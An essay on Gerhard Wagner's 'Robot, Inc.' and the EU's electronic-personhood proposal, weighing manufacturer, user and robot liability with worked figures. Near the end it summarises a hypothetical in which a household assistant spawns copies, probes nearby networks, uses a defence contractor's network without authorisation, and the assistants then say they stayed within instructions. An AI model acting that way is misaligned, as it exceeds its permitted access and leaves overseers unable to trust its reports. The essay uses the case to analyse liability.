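# Gerhard Wagner's "Robot, Inc.": legal personhood and liability for autonomous systems

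## The proposal to make robots legal persons, and the question Wagner asked of it

When an autonomous machine injures someone, courts and lawmakers must decide who pays. Usually that is the manufacturer, the user, or the victim, who bears the cost if nobody else does. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider whether the most advanced robots should one day become "electronic persons" that owe compensation for the damage they cause.

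Gerhard Wagner responded to the proposal to make robots legal persons in *Robot, Inc.*, a 2019 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. He holds a chair in private law, business law, and law and economics at Humboldt University in Berlin. While other writers were arguing about what robots are, whether they think and whether they deserve rights, Wagner asked whether holding robots liable would allocate the cost of accidents better than holding manufacturers and users liable. He thought it mostly would not.

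### Who pays under ordinary law

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Human beings are legal persons. A bakery that trades as a limited company is one too, so it can own its ovens, sign a lease and sue a supplier. Damages are money that a court orders one person to pay another to make up for harm. If the bakery's van knocks down a neighbour's fence, the damages are roughly the price of a new fence.

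Whether the bakery owes that money depends on which rule applies. Under fault-based liability, people pay for harm they cause on purpose or through lack of due care. A cyclist who hits a pedestrian owes damages if he was reading a message, but not if he was riding carefully and the pedestrian stepped in front of him. Under strict liability, people pay even if they were careful. In many countries, a dog owner must pay for a bite no matter how well she trained the dog. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects in their products, such as a scald from a new kettle whose handle snaps off. Under the EU directive in force when the Parliament voted, the scalded person had to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them.

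New machines have changed these rules before. Wagner recounts the German history in a chapter of Faust and Schäfer's *Zivilrechtliche und rechtsökonomische Probleme des Internet und der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019). In 1838, two years after the Berlin–Potsdam railway applied for a licence, Prussia adopted a railway act, conceived by the jurist Savigny, that made railway companies liable for all damage to passengers, goods and bystanders. A company could escape liability only by proving that the victim was to blame or that an unavoidable outside accident had caused the damage, and the dangers of running a railway did not count as such an accident. German lawmakers later extended the model to cars (1908), aircraft (1922) and nuclear plants (1959–60). In all these cases the liable party was still a person or a company, whereas the 2017 proposal would have made the robot itself liable.

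### The resolution of 16 February 2017

The idea came from the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member in charge of the file, presented a draft report that spoke of electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". The full Parliament adopted a narrower text in February 2017. That text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, omits the rights and keeps only the obligation to make good the damage.

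Members justified the idea by arguing that the existing rules work where someone can trace the harm to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but leave a gap where nobody can. A robot that learns from its own experience may do things that nobody foresaw, and the victim may then be unable to identify anyone to sue. The members described a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", depending on how sophisticated its interaction with its environment is, and did not claim that robots have minds. They also wanted a "smart robot" to have at least some physical form, which would exclude a program that only negotiates contracts. Wagner uses "robot" for software agents too.

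Most of the liability options in paragraphs 49 to 59 are ordinary. The Parliament asked the Commission to choose between strict liability, under which the victim would have to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning, and a "risk management approach", under which the person best able to minimise the risk would be liable. Under either approach, the Parliament thought, victims of personal injury should not recover less merely because a machine caused the harm. It also thought that the longer someone had trained a robot, the greater that trainer's responsibility should be. It suggested compulsory insurance, like that for cars, and a fund to cover uninsured cases. In paragraph 56, it noted that, at least for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

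Paragraph 59 lists solutions for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" in a future impact assessment. One is limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who pay into a compensation fund or jointly take out insurance. Another is a public register linking each robot to its fund. Electronic personality comes last, at point (f), and is worded tentatively. The Commission was to consider "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It was also to consider "possibly" applying electronic personality where robots decide autonomously or deal with third parties independently.

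None of this created law. Under the EU treaties, the Parliament can request a proposal from the Commission, which may decline if it gives reasons. Had the Commission agreed, the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, would still have had to pass the directive. The request was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The Parliament asked for a directive that followed the recommendations in its annex, which covers compulsory insurance, a fund and a register but not electronic persons, so a directive that followed the annex exactly would not have created any. The Parliament later abandoned the idea of electronic persons.

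Point (f) was tentative, but it was worth a law review article because it raised the question of who owes compensation. The other options do not settle this, since insurance and funds are only ways of finding the money.

### What Wagner set out to test

Wagner's article appeared in a symposium issue on 2 November 2019. Eidenmüller and Wagner (2021) reprinted it, without changes of substance, as a chapter of their book *Law by Algorithm*. The first two of the article's four parts discuss what makes something a person, what it would mean to grant personhood for liability alone, and what liability is for. The third part deals with manufacturers and users, and the fourth with robots as debtors. Wagner concludes that product liability should be the default, supplemented by user liability. Making the robot itself liable risks leaving victims to bear the cost of accidents, unless lawmakers require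 someone to fund the robot's liabilities.

Wagner considers the liability of robots last, and his chapter in Faust and Schäfer explains why. He describes autonomous systems as surrounded by legal persons. People wrote the software, a company sold the product, someone bought it, and someone may have decided to use it that day. They are still there when software replaces the driver whom courts used to hold liable, even if the driver's absence makes it tempting to invent a new legal person. One can't tell whether the law needs another debtor without first working out how much the existing ones owe. This is a fair reply to the Parliament's argument about a liability gap, but it doesn't refute it, because a victim may still be unable to prove a case against any of the possible defendants.

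Wagner also disagrees with the Parliament about the aim of liability. As he reads the resolution, the members cared mainly about legal certainty and compensating victims. He thinks the main purpose of liability is to prevent harm, up to the point where further prevention costs more than it saves.

Some invented figures make this concrete. A delivery robot has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a €10,000 injury, so the expected harm is €100. A better sensor costs €40 a year and halves the chance, which saves €50. Someone should fit the sensor. In general a precaution is worth taking when

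$$B < \Delta p \times L$$

where $B$ is its cost, $\Delta p$ the fall in the probability of an accident and $L$ the loss if the accident happens.

Fault-based and strict liability can both lead an operator to fit the sensor. Under a fault rule, a court compares the sensor's cost with the expected harm it prevents after an accident has happened, and an operator who skipped the sensor owes damages. Under strict liability, the operator makes that comparison beforehand, because he will pay for every injury anyway. The rules differ over the €50 of expected harm that remains once the sensor is fitted. A careful operator owes nothing for it under a fault rule, so victims bear it, the price of the service is €50 too low, and people use the service too much. Under strict liability, the price includes the €50.

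A compensation fund that pays every victim in full does well by the Parliament's standard. It still does badly by Wagner's if contributions stay the same however many people the robots hurt, because the fund then gives nobody a reason to buy the sensor.

### Personhood as a choice

Before he can apply that test, Wagner has to answer people who think the matter is already settled because robots either have what it takes to be a person or lack it. He starts with what he calls "laundry lists" of the qualities that a person must have, such as intelligence or intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts and aims that are about something). These lists don't match the persons whom the law already recognises. A newborn baby is a legal person despite lacking most of the listed qualities, while a chimpanzee, which has more of them, is almost everywhere not a legal person.

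Wagner next considers two families of philosophical theories. Deontological theories, which judge by duties and rights, tend to tie personhood to autonomy in Kant's sense, the ability to set one's own ends and bind oneself by reasons. This is far more than the technological autonomy the Parliament had in mind. Consequentialist theories judge by outcomes, and for Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, the test was whether a being can suffer. To apply either theory to a robot, a judge would need to know something about its inner life, which would be hard to establish in an injury lawsuit. Neither theory explains why a limited company is a legal person.

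Wagner reaches the pragmatic conclusion that the legal system has discretion over whom or what it treats as a person, and should use that discretion for a purpose. In a summary of his companion paper, Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018), he called entity status "a functional concept" that nobody can define by biological, intellectual or ethical properties. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a philosophy blog, argues similarly that legal systems have made corporations and even rivers legal persons and could do the same for robots, so the main question is whether they should.

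This is hard to fault as a description of the law. Companies are legal persons and have no minds, so legal persons do not need minds. The description also refutes the arguments that robots cannot be legal persons because they do not think, and that they must be legal persons once they do.

Wagner's opponents can also cite companies, arguing that if lawmakers could make a pile of capital a legal person because it was convenient, they could do the same for a robot. Part of the answer is that people run companies. Wagner notes in his German chapter that even when a court holds a company liable, human beings made the decisions that led there and will make the next ones. Damages hurt shareholders, who press managers, who change how the firm behaves. A robot has no people inside it to respond this way, and those who can make it safer are its manufacturer and its user. The other part of the answer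 is that company law protects shareholders and managers from the company's debts. Personhood for robots would protect manufacturers and users in the same way, which is Wagner's main objection to it.

Lawmakers can also grant some of the rights and duties that make up legal personhood without granting the rest. An American company, for example, has free-speech rights but cannot vote. Wagner's narrowest version is the liability subject, an entity that a court can order to pay damages but that need not have any other rights or duties. That status alone would not allow a robot to marry, stand for office or object to its owner switching it off. This is close to what the Parliament described in point (f), and much less than the talk of "robot rights" suggested. But a duty to pay does not help a victim if the robot has no money, so someone else has to provide it with assets or insurance.

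### What the functional view leaves out

Wagner's co-author, Horst Eidenmüller, a commercial lawyer at Oxford, has a different starting point. In his own chapter of *Law by Algorithm*, first published in 2017, he argues that robot law depends on the "deep normative structure" of a society, roughly its basic moral outlook. If that outlook is utilitarian, he thinks, smart robots should before long have legal personality, own property and make contracts. He rejects this outcome, arguing that machines cannot think and that the law should respect something particular about being human.

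Wagner and Eidenmüller are both wary of making robots legal persons, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. Wagner considers only accident costs and social welfare, and Eidenmüller would expect someone who reasons that way to welcome robots as persons. Wagner does not, partly because he is asking about liability, while Eidenmüller is asking about the whole bundle of rights and duties. They acknowledge in their introduction that their chapters differ, for example on whether thinking about robot liability requires economic analysis. Eidenmüller's approach addresses what many people worry about, but it is risky because it makes the law depend on a claim about what machines cannot do, whereas Wagner's argument would still hold if a machine could think.

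Treating legal status as a tool for lawmakers' purposes is harder to defend if a machine can suffer. A defender of moral status for machines would say that Wagner has left out the machine itself. Personhood also protects whoever holds it. If a machine had interests of its own, lawmakers would have to ask whether anyone may own, copy or delete it, and the cost of accidents has no bearing on that. The defender can also point out that, as Philosophical Disquisitions notes, legal systems denied personhood to women and slaves. Those rules served the purposes of the people who made them, so someone who sees legal status only as a tool for such purposes can describe the injustice accurately but can't explain why it was wrong.

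Wagner has a good reply when it comes to the Parliament's actual proposal, which would have made robots liable for the damage they cause. A machine that could suffer would gain nothing from being open to lawsuits, and lawmakers can forbid cruelty to it without making it a person, as they already do for animals. But his statement about entity status is broader than that reply. It is right as a point about definitions, since the concept of a legal person doesn't require a mind. That doesn't make the capacity to suffer a bad reason to grant the status, because lawmakers are free to choose its purpose and could choose to protect the machine.

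## Deciding what the manufacturer and the user should pay for

The sensor example weighed one precaution against the harm it prevents. Wagner's full standard takes in two more costs. In his view a good liability rule makes this sum as small as possible:

$$C = H + B + R + A$$

$H$ is the expected loss from accidents and $B$ is what people spend on preventing them. $A$ is the administrative cost of lawyers, courts and claims handlers. $R$ is the cost of bearing risk. Many people would rather pay €230 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing €20,000, although the average loss is €200. The extra €30 is what the uncertainty costs them, and an insurer that pools thousands of such risks can remove most of that cost.

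Compensation is not a separate factor in this calculation, because it doesn't help a lawmaker decide who should pay. If a robot breaks a pedestrian's wrist, she is equally well off whether the money comes from the manufacturer, the user, a fund or her own accident insurer. If compensation were the only aim, a public insurance scheme would probably achieve it at lower cost than lawsuits, because nobody would have to argue about responsibility. The reason to accept the extra cost of lawsuits is that they can make someone who could have prevented the accident pay for it.

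Manufacturers of new machines sometimes ask lawmakers to limit their liability while the technology is young. Wagner rejects this, and a simple example supports him. Suppose a robot causes €200 of harm a year. If it earns its owner €300 a year beyond its other costs, it can cover the harm and still be worth running. If it earns only €150, it makes society €50 poorer each year, and limiting liability keeps it in use at the expense of the people it harms. A government that wants to encourage robotics can fund research from taxes instead.

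Defenders of a liability shield have a point when the robot's human competitors don't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a human courier causes €300 of harm a year, but only a third of it through carelessness, so his employer pays €100 under a fault rule. A robot that causes €200 of harm a year is safer, but it looks more expensive if all of that harm must be compensated. The better remedy is to put couriers and robots under the same rule. If lawmakers change the rule only for robots, they may slow a technology that would have prevented injuries.

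### Control moves from the driver to the programmer

In *Robot, Inc.*, Wagner expects digital technology to upset the existing division of responsibility between manufacturers and suppliers on one side and owners, operators and users on the other. His reason is that control over the machine is moving from the user to the software. The manufacturer of an ordinary car supplies working brakes, and the driver decides when to press them. In an autonomous car, software controls the braking, and every car of that model runs the same software.

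Wagner concludes on Oxford Law Blogs that the manufacturer is now clearly the "cheapest cost avoider", the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for the party able to prevent an accident at the lowest cost. An owner who watched the road, ready to take over, would lose the free time he bought the car for and would often react too late, and every other owner would have to keep watch too. A programmer can change the whole fleet's behaviour with one update. The manufacturer can also collect reports from thousands of cars, while a given owner may never see an accident.

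This argument assumes a closed system, where hardware and software are sold as one product and the user can't alter the safety functions. Systems that users assemble or modify themselves need a different solution, which involves insuring the robot. Even in a closed system, the user is still responsible for some things, such as cleaning the cameras, installing updates and keeping an indoor robot off icy pavement. Wagner thinks fault-based liability covers these well enough. An owner who tapes over a camera has to pay for any injury that results. Making careful owners pay too wouldn't prevent accidents that are outside their control.

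But it might lead him to send the robot out less often, so Wagner's case for fault-based liability is weaker where the amount of use matters more than how the user behaves.

### A fleet of 10,000 robots

The 2017 resolution seemed to Wagner to count on strict or nearly strict liability for users. An invented example shows what he has against that. A manufacturer has 10,000 delivery robots in service. Each year 1 per cent of them cause an accident, and each accident costs €20,000, so the yearly harm is

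$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times €20{,}000 = €2{,}000{,}000$$

or €200 per robot. A software fix costing €500,000 would halve the number of accidents. It costs €50 per robot and prevents €100 of harm in the first year alone, so someone should make it.

If the manufacturer must pay for the accidents, it will fix the software, because the fix costs €500,000 and reduces what it owes from €2 million to €1 million. Even if a court made it pay only for the 50 accidents that the fix would have prevented, it would owe €1 million for not fixing the software, twice what the fix costs.

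If users are strictly liable instead and can't recover anything from the manufacturer, the manufacturer saves €500,000 by not making the fix. Wagner objects that this rule moves accident costs away from the party that controls the safety features. It does mean that users get sued instead of the manufacturer, but whether it also stops the fix depends on the buyers. A buyer who knows that the improved robot will cut his expected liability from €200 to €100 will pay up to €100 more for it. The manufacturer can charge him €70 more, cover the €50 cost of the fix and keep the remaining €20, so it has a reason to make the fix, just as it would if it were liable itself.

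This works only if buyers can tell a safer robot from one that is only advertised as safer. If they can't, a manufacturer that can charge the extra €70 just by claiming the robot is safer earns more by skipping the fix, and buyers who suspect this won't pay the extra. An insurer that sees the claims for a whole model can help by charging, for example, €200 to insure the old version and €100 to insure the new one, so that buyers need to compare only the premiums. But the insurer needs a few years of claims to set those premiums, and the software may change every month.

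A further difficulty is that a manufacturer has to sell updates to the robots' owners if it doesn't remain liable, which would give it a reason to keep improving robots it sold long ago. At €60 a copy, 8,334 of the 10,000 owners would have to buy an update for the manufacturer to recover €500,000.

A right of recourse would shift the cost back to the manufacturer, but the parties would have to settle each accident twice, first between victim and user and then between user and manufacturer. Wagner calls the added administrative cost wasteful. The table assumes that users can recover everything they pay and that each recovery costs €3,000 in legal and handling fees. It leaves out the cost of the victim's claim, which is the same in every row.

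| Who pays the victim | Is the fix made? | Harm | Fix | Recourse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Yes | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | – | €1,500,000 |
| User, and buyers can judge safety | Yes | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | – | €1,500,000 |
| User, and buyers can't judge safety | No | €2,000,000 | – | – | €2,000,000 |
| User, with full recourse | Yes | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €150,000 | €1,650,000 |

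Wagner's objection to strict user liability is about information. It is convincing when a new product is sold to households, but much less so when a logistics company leases 2,000 robots, keeps its own accident statistics and can bargain over the price.

Cars are a special case because strict liability already applies to them. In Germany, a car's keeper, usually its owner, must pay for injuries that its operation causes, whoever was driving. Wagner would keep that rule for autonomous cars and let the keeper's insurer seek recourse against the manufacturer. This is slightly at odds with his complaint that recourse is wasteful. But car owners already have to carry insurance, and an insurer with thousands of policies on one model can spot a pattern and settle with the manufacturer in bulk. Lawmakers would have to create a similar arrangement for lawnmowers or delivery robots if they wanted one.

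### When is an algorithm defective?

The insurer's recourse, like the victim's own product liability claim, depends on showing that the product was defective. Wagner rejects the common view that the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, the law in force when he wrote, made manufacturers strictly liable. To decide whether a design is defective, a court weighs the cost of precautions against the probability and size of the harm, the same factors it uses to decide whether someone was careless. A manufacturer whose design passes that test owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

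Wagner thinks it is inadequate to judge an algorithm by whether a competent human would have avoided the accident, because algorithms outperform people in many ways and the accidents they still cause are different ones. Imagine a delivery robot that never gets tired or distracted and has a tenth of the accidents of human couriers, but occasionally drives into a glass door that any courier would have noticed. It would fail this human-driver test when it hit the door. The test can also be too lenient. If a child runs out and no human could have stopped in time, the robot passes, even if a robot with ordinary software could have stopped easily.

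One can instead compare algorithms with each other, which Wagner calls the system-based concept of defect. He worries that every algorithm except the best would then count as defective. Suppose three manufacturers sell similar vehicles, which have 2, 3 and 4 accidents per million kilometres, and each accident again costs €20,000.

| Manufacturer | Accidents per million km | Harm | Pays if only the best algorithm passes | Pays under strict liability |
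|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 |
| B | 3 | €60,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| C | 4 | €80,000 | €80,000 | €80,000 |

B's vehicles cause €20,000 more harm than A's, but B pays €60,000 more. A could raise its prices substantially before B became competitive, and B might leave the market even though its vehicles are nearly as safe as A's and may be far safer than human drivers. Wagner finds it hard to see how fair competition could survive this. Under the directive, a product did not become defective merely because someone later sold a better one. This reduced the problem slightly, but it does not help B if A's vehicle was on sale first.

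The last column suggests a solution to which Wagner's objection doesn't apply. If each manufacturer pays for all its own accidents, B pays exactly €20,000 more than A, which is the difference in harm. A also has a reason to prevent its two remaining accidents, whereas under the best-algorithm test it only has to remain safer than B.

A court that wants to keep the requirement of a defect can look at the accident record of the whole fleet and ask whether the manufacturer passed up an improvement that was worth its cost. In the fleet of 10,000 robots, the manufacturer did, because spending €500,000 would have prevented €1 million of harm. This is a better test than asking what a human would have done in the half second before one collision. It also fits how manufacturers work, since they choose software for the whole fleet.

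But accident records can mislead. If accidents are independent, a manufacturer whose true rate is 3 accidents per million kilometres will record 2 or fewer over that distance about 42 per cent of the time, so a small fleet can look as safe as A's by luck. Over 100 million kilometres, the gap between 200 accidents and 300 is far too large to be chance, but one fleet may have driven on motorways and the other in city centres. The manufacturer also holds most of the data that a victim would need to prove any of this.

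Wagner doesn't settle which standard a court should use to decide whether a fleet is defective. The court could compare each fleet with human drivers, with the average fleet, or with the best improvement available at a reasonable price, and B is defective under some of these standards but not others. A court also needs to know whether the manufacturer of a defective fleet owes damages for all the fleet's accidents or only for those that a better algorithm would have avoided. For B, damages would be €60,000 under the first rule and €20,000 under the second. These gaps matter a good deal because Wagner wants to rely mainly on product liability.

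### Letting the manufacturer pay for whatever is left

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, use an economic model to study a rule they call manufacturer residual liability, which does not depend on whether the robot was defective. Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents that their own negligence caused, which gives both a reason to be careful. The manufacturer pays for all other accidents. Parisi makes explicit in *Liability or no liability?* that these include accidents in which the robot had no defect and did not malfunction.

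In the fleet example, the two approaches lead to different results once the manufacturer has made the fix. The remaining fifty accidents a year cost €1 million. If no further improvement is worth its price and the users were careful, the victims bear that cost under Wagner's combination of product liability and user fault. Under residual liability, the manufacturer bears it and adds €100 a year to the price of each robot.

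A manufacturer that has to pay for every remaining accident has a reason to look for improvements that nobody else knows about. Product liability gives it little reason to search, because a victim can't easily prove that the lack of an undiscovered improvement was a defect. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers could find an improvement that costs €300,000 and prevents €400,000 of harm. If the manufacturer has to pay for that harm, it gains €100,000 by finding the improvement.

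The price also changes. Guerra and colleagues argue that their rule makes safer robots cheaper and drives unsafe technology out of the market, and that the manufacturer's liability is passed on through the price to operators, who then use robots to the right extent. In the table above, C would have to charge €40,000 more than A per million kilometres or improve its software. But the effect on use depends on how manufacturers charge. With a lease priced by the kilometre, people who drive more pay more of the cost. A single purchase price discourages some people from buying a robot, but an owner who runs one for 3,000 hours a year pays no more than an owner who runs one for 300.

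In *Robotic Torts* (2024), Guerra, Parisi and colleagues brought together their earlier work and kept the proposal. It has much in common with Wagner's, since users are liable for their own negligence and manufacturers for most of the rest. By his own standard, it also seems to be an improvement for closed systems, because it addresses undiscovered precautions and the amount of use, which a defect test mostly misses.

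The drawback of this rule is that it makes the manufacturer an insurer against bad luck. If a careful pedestrian faints and falls against a robot that is standing still where it should be, a court needs some way to decide whether the robot caused the injury. The manufacturer will also have every reason to argue that the operator was negligent, and if winning that argument frees it from paying, it loses the incentive to design for careless people. Suppose one owner in twenty forgets to clean the camera, and a €2 sensor would stop the robot from moving when the camera is dirty. If the owner has to pay for all the harm, liability gives the manufacturer no reason to add the sensor. Under product liability, a court can call the robot defective without it, because the manufacturer should have expected some owners to forget.

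### Strict liability for AI in general

People disagree about whether lawmakers should go further and impose strict liability on all AI. The arguments for it are mostly those above, applied more broadly. A victim may be unable to show why a learning system behaved as it did, or what a better one would have done. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove either, and the court would not have to choose between tests for defect. The price of the system would also reflect the cost of the remaining harm.

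The case against strict liability for AI starts with the breadth of the category. Earlier strict liability rules covered particular hazards, such as trains, cars and nuclear plants. "AI" covers both a two-tonne vehicle and a program that sorts holiday photographs, and knowing that both run on learned software is little help in judging how much harm either can do. Economists have also developed much of the theory using autonomous vehicles, which are a convenient case because they injure strangers in physical collisions that can be counted per kilometre driven. If an investor loses money by following a program's poor advice, it is much harder to say how much of the loss the program caused and how much he caused by following it.

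A hospital's diagnostic program might miss fewer tumours than its doctors do. If the program's supplier pays for every miss and the doctors pay only for careless ones, the hospital may have a financial reason to keep the worse method. The supplier could raise its price to cover the difference, but the hospital would pay it only if it gained enough from the better diagnoses, and many of the gains go to patients and their families.

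These objections are strong against a rule for everything that counts as AI, but weak against strict liability for the manufacturers of closed physical machines that can injure bystanders. They are especially weak where the keeper of the human-driven version is already strictly liable, as with cars in Germany. They also don't justify making the ordinary user strictly liable for software that only the manufacturer can change.

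## Testing whether a liable robot would do better

Suppose lawmakers let a pedestrian sue the delivery robot that injured her, and a court orders the robot to pay her €20,000. The robot has no bank account or wages, and someone else owns it, so she cannot collect. If her claim against the robot replaces her claims against the manufacturer and the user, she bears the cost of the accident.

Wagner's main objection is that making robots liable would shield manufacturers and users. They would still decide how safe the robots are and where the robots go, but they wouldn't pay for injuries. On Oxford Law Blogs, he writes that this would destroy any incentive to take care. That is a little too strong, since a manufacturer whose robots keep hitting people may lose customers. But the pedestrians usually aren't its customers, and buyers may not care much about them.

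### Why accident victims are worse off than lenders

Lawmakers accept this kind of shield for companies. If a company with €25,000 owes €100,000, its shareholders lose their investment and its creditors go without the other €75,000. A bank can protect itself by charging more interest, taking a mortgage over the premises or asking the owner to guarantee the loan, but a pedestrian can't negotiate in advance with every company whose van might hit her.

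*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, shows how an owner can limit liability by dividing a business among many companies. A taxi had run down a pedestrian, and the company that owned it had only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000 on each. The pedestrian alleged that one man, Carlton, had split his business into ten such companies. New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay merely for having done so, and said that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. Making every robot a legal person would split up a fleet in the same way, without the owner having to register a company for each robot.

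### Finding the money

Supporters of electronic persons want manufacturers, users or both to provide the robot with money by paying into a fund. Wagner compares this to the minimum capital that company law often requires. He thinks compulsory liability insurance would be more efficient, and he would require whoever puts a robot on the market or "sets it free" to buy a minimum amount of cover.

The fleet of 10,000 robots shows why, at least if each robot has to hold its own assets. To be sure of paying for one accident, each robot would need €20,000, so the fleet would lock up €200 million to cover €2 million of harm a year. If that money could earn 3 per cent more elsewhere, locking it up costs €6 million a year, three times the harm. An insurer covering the whole fleet would expect about 100 accidents a year. If accidents are independent, there will very rarely be more than 130, so €2.6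 million would nearly always cover the year's claims. One bad software update could cause accidents across the fleet, so a prudent insurer would hold more than that or buy reinsurance. It still wouldn't need €200 million, which would pay for every robot to have an accident in the same year.

A shared fund also pools the risk, but an insurer has a commercial reason to charge more for dangerous models. If an insurer charges everyone the same, a competitor can attract the owners of safe models with lower premiums.

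Whichever method lawmakers choose, manufacturers and users pay in the end. The manufacturer buys the insurance and adds the premium to the price, or the user buys it directly. Letting the robot keep part of its earnings makes no difference, because that money would otherwise go to its owner.

How much they pay depends on the cover. Suppose that premiums follow the accident record and reach the manufacturer, either because it pays them or because buyers pay less for a robot that is expensive to insure. The €500,000 software fix prevents 50 accidents a year. If insurance pays up to $k$ per accident, where $k$ is at most €20,000, the fix saves the manufacturer

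$$50 \times k$$

and the manufacturer makes it only if $k$ is above €10,000.

| Cover per accident | What the fix saves the manufacturer | Does it make the fix? | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | No | €2,000,000 |
| €8,000 | €400,000 | No | €1,200,000 |
| €12,000 | €600,000 | Yes | €400,000 |
| €20,000 | €1,000,000 | Yes | €0 |

With €8,000 of cover, every victim gets some money, but the robots injure as many people as they would with no insurance. With €12,000, the manufacturer makes the fix, although victims still bear €400,000 of their losses and each robot is €40 a year too cheap.

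Low insurance cover is also more harmful than it appears in the table, because real accidents vary in size. Suppose 99 of the 100 accidents cost €5,000 each and the last, which leaves a child in need of lifelong care, costs €1,505,000. The total is still €2 million. If insurance pays at most €100,000 per accident, preventing the worst one saves only €100,000 in claims, so the manufacturer won't spend €300,000 on a precaution that would prevent it.

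Wagner accepts that there may be arguments for limiting what manufacturers and users owe. But he objects to "buried" caps, which lawmakers adopt without discussion because they come with the idea of an ePerson. German road traffic law, by contrast, openly caps a car keeper's strict liability for personal injury at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the accident. Anyone who thinks those figures are too low can argue for higher ones.

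### When nobody can tell which part failed

Wagner makes an exception for unbundled systems. Suppose a café owner buys a robot's chassis from one firm and its navigation software from another, then raises the robot's speed limit himself. The robot injures a passer-by, who suffers €20,000 in losses. One of the three parties is certainly liable, and each is equally likely to be. Suing any one of them would cost her €8,000, win or lose, and recover €6,667 on average. Suing all three would cost €24,000, more than her losses. She is therefore better off not suing.

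Wagner thinks it would be unacceptable to make the victim work out which component caused the harm. In this case, a liable robot with compulsory insurance would serve a proper function as a "one-stop-shop" for victims. The victim would claim from the robot's insurer, which would pay her and then seek recourse against the chassis maker, the programmer or the café owner. If the insurer couldn't prove who was responsible, it would bear the loss.

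Someone still has to find out what went wrong, and Wagner is unsure what that will cost. He hopes the data these systems record will settle the facts. But records help less if every part worked as its maker intended and only the combination was dangerous, as when a robot with brakes designed for 6 km/h has been set to run at 12 km/h.

The robot also probably does not need to be a legal person for any of this. In the EU, people injured by a car can claim directly from its insurer, even though the car is not a legal person. Lawmakers could make the keeper of an unbundled robot strictly liable, require insurance and give victims the same direct claim. Personhood adds something only if there is no keeper to sue or if lawmakers want to protect the keeper.

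Many software agents in 2026 resemble the café's robot. One firm trains the model, another writes the software that lets it use tools, and the user connects their email and bank account. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that offers to speed up the internet connection. It launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits the user because one of these systems has used a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The main assistants all say they stayed within the user's instructions, and the small agents no longer exist.

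Wagner didn't write about agents like these, so applying his exception to them is an inference from his reasons. The exception suits the victim's position, since the contractor is even less likely to find the responsible party than the passer-by outside the café. But an agent would be harder to insure than a delivery robot. The robot has a body and a serial number, so it is clear which policy covers it, whereas an agent may consist of dozens of programs that run for twenty minutes. Someone has to decide which of those programs the policy covers before an insurer can price it.

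Other agents are closer to closed systems. If one company trains the model, runs it on its own servers and controls the updates, it determines the agent's behaviour much as a carmaker determines a self-driving car's. Wagner predicted in *Robot, Inc.* that AI would blur the distinction between goods and services. Hosted agents do blur it, but this doesn't justify making someone other than the company liable to victims. Fault-based liability can cover a user who carelessly gives the agent access to the wrong account.

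### Can the robot and the people behind it both be liable?

The robot's liability need not replace everyone else's, although the shield argument assumes that it does. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks someone down, both she and her employer owe damages, although the victim can collect only once. Arbel and colleagues point out that it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable after one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Lawmakers could likewise let victims sue the robot, the manufacturer and the user. The 2017 resolution allowed for this, because it listed limited liability and electronic personality as separate options.

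This is a good answer to the charge of externalisation, but it means that personhood adds little in a closed system. If the manufacturer remains fully liable, a claim against the robot helps when the manufacturer is bankrupt or when the robot had no defect. Lawmakers can deal with bankruptcy by requiring manufacturers to carry insurance, and with accidents not caused by a defect by making them strictly liable.

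Companies would also try to use shared liability to protect themselves. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this defence. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls the argument predictable and warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will use it to limit their own liability.

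In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposes avoiding this by giving software agents only the status they need to act for someone else, rather than full personality. A program could make a contract on behalf of its principal, the person or company it acts for. If the program did something that would count as a breach of duty in a human assistant, the principal would owe damages, much as an employer does for an employee. The program would have no assets or liabilities of its own. Where systems are so interconnected that nobody can isolate a single decision, a common pool would pay.

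Wagner's worries about penniless debtors don't apply to Teubner's rule, because a human being or a company always pays. But his complaint about strict user liability does apply, because the principal is usually the user, who can't change how a closed system makes decisions. The rule therefore suits a bank that writes its own trading software much better than a family with a robot lawnmower. It also requires a court to decide when a program has breached a duty, which brings back the problem of whether to compare the program with people or with other programs.

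Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2015 that company law already allows something close to personhood for software. A US limited liability company (LLC) can largely write its own rules for making decisions. A founder can set one up, commit it in its operating agreement to act on a particular program's output, and then resign as its last member. The program then controls a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, though it isn't one itself. Other scholars dispute whether the law allows a company to continue without members.

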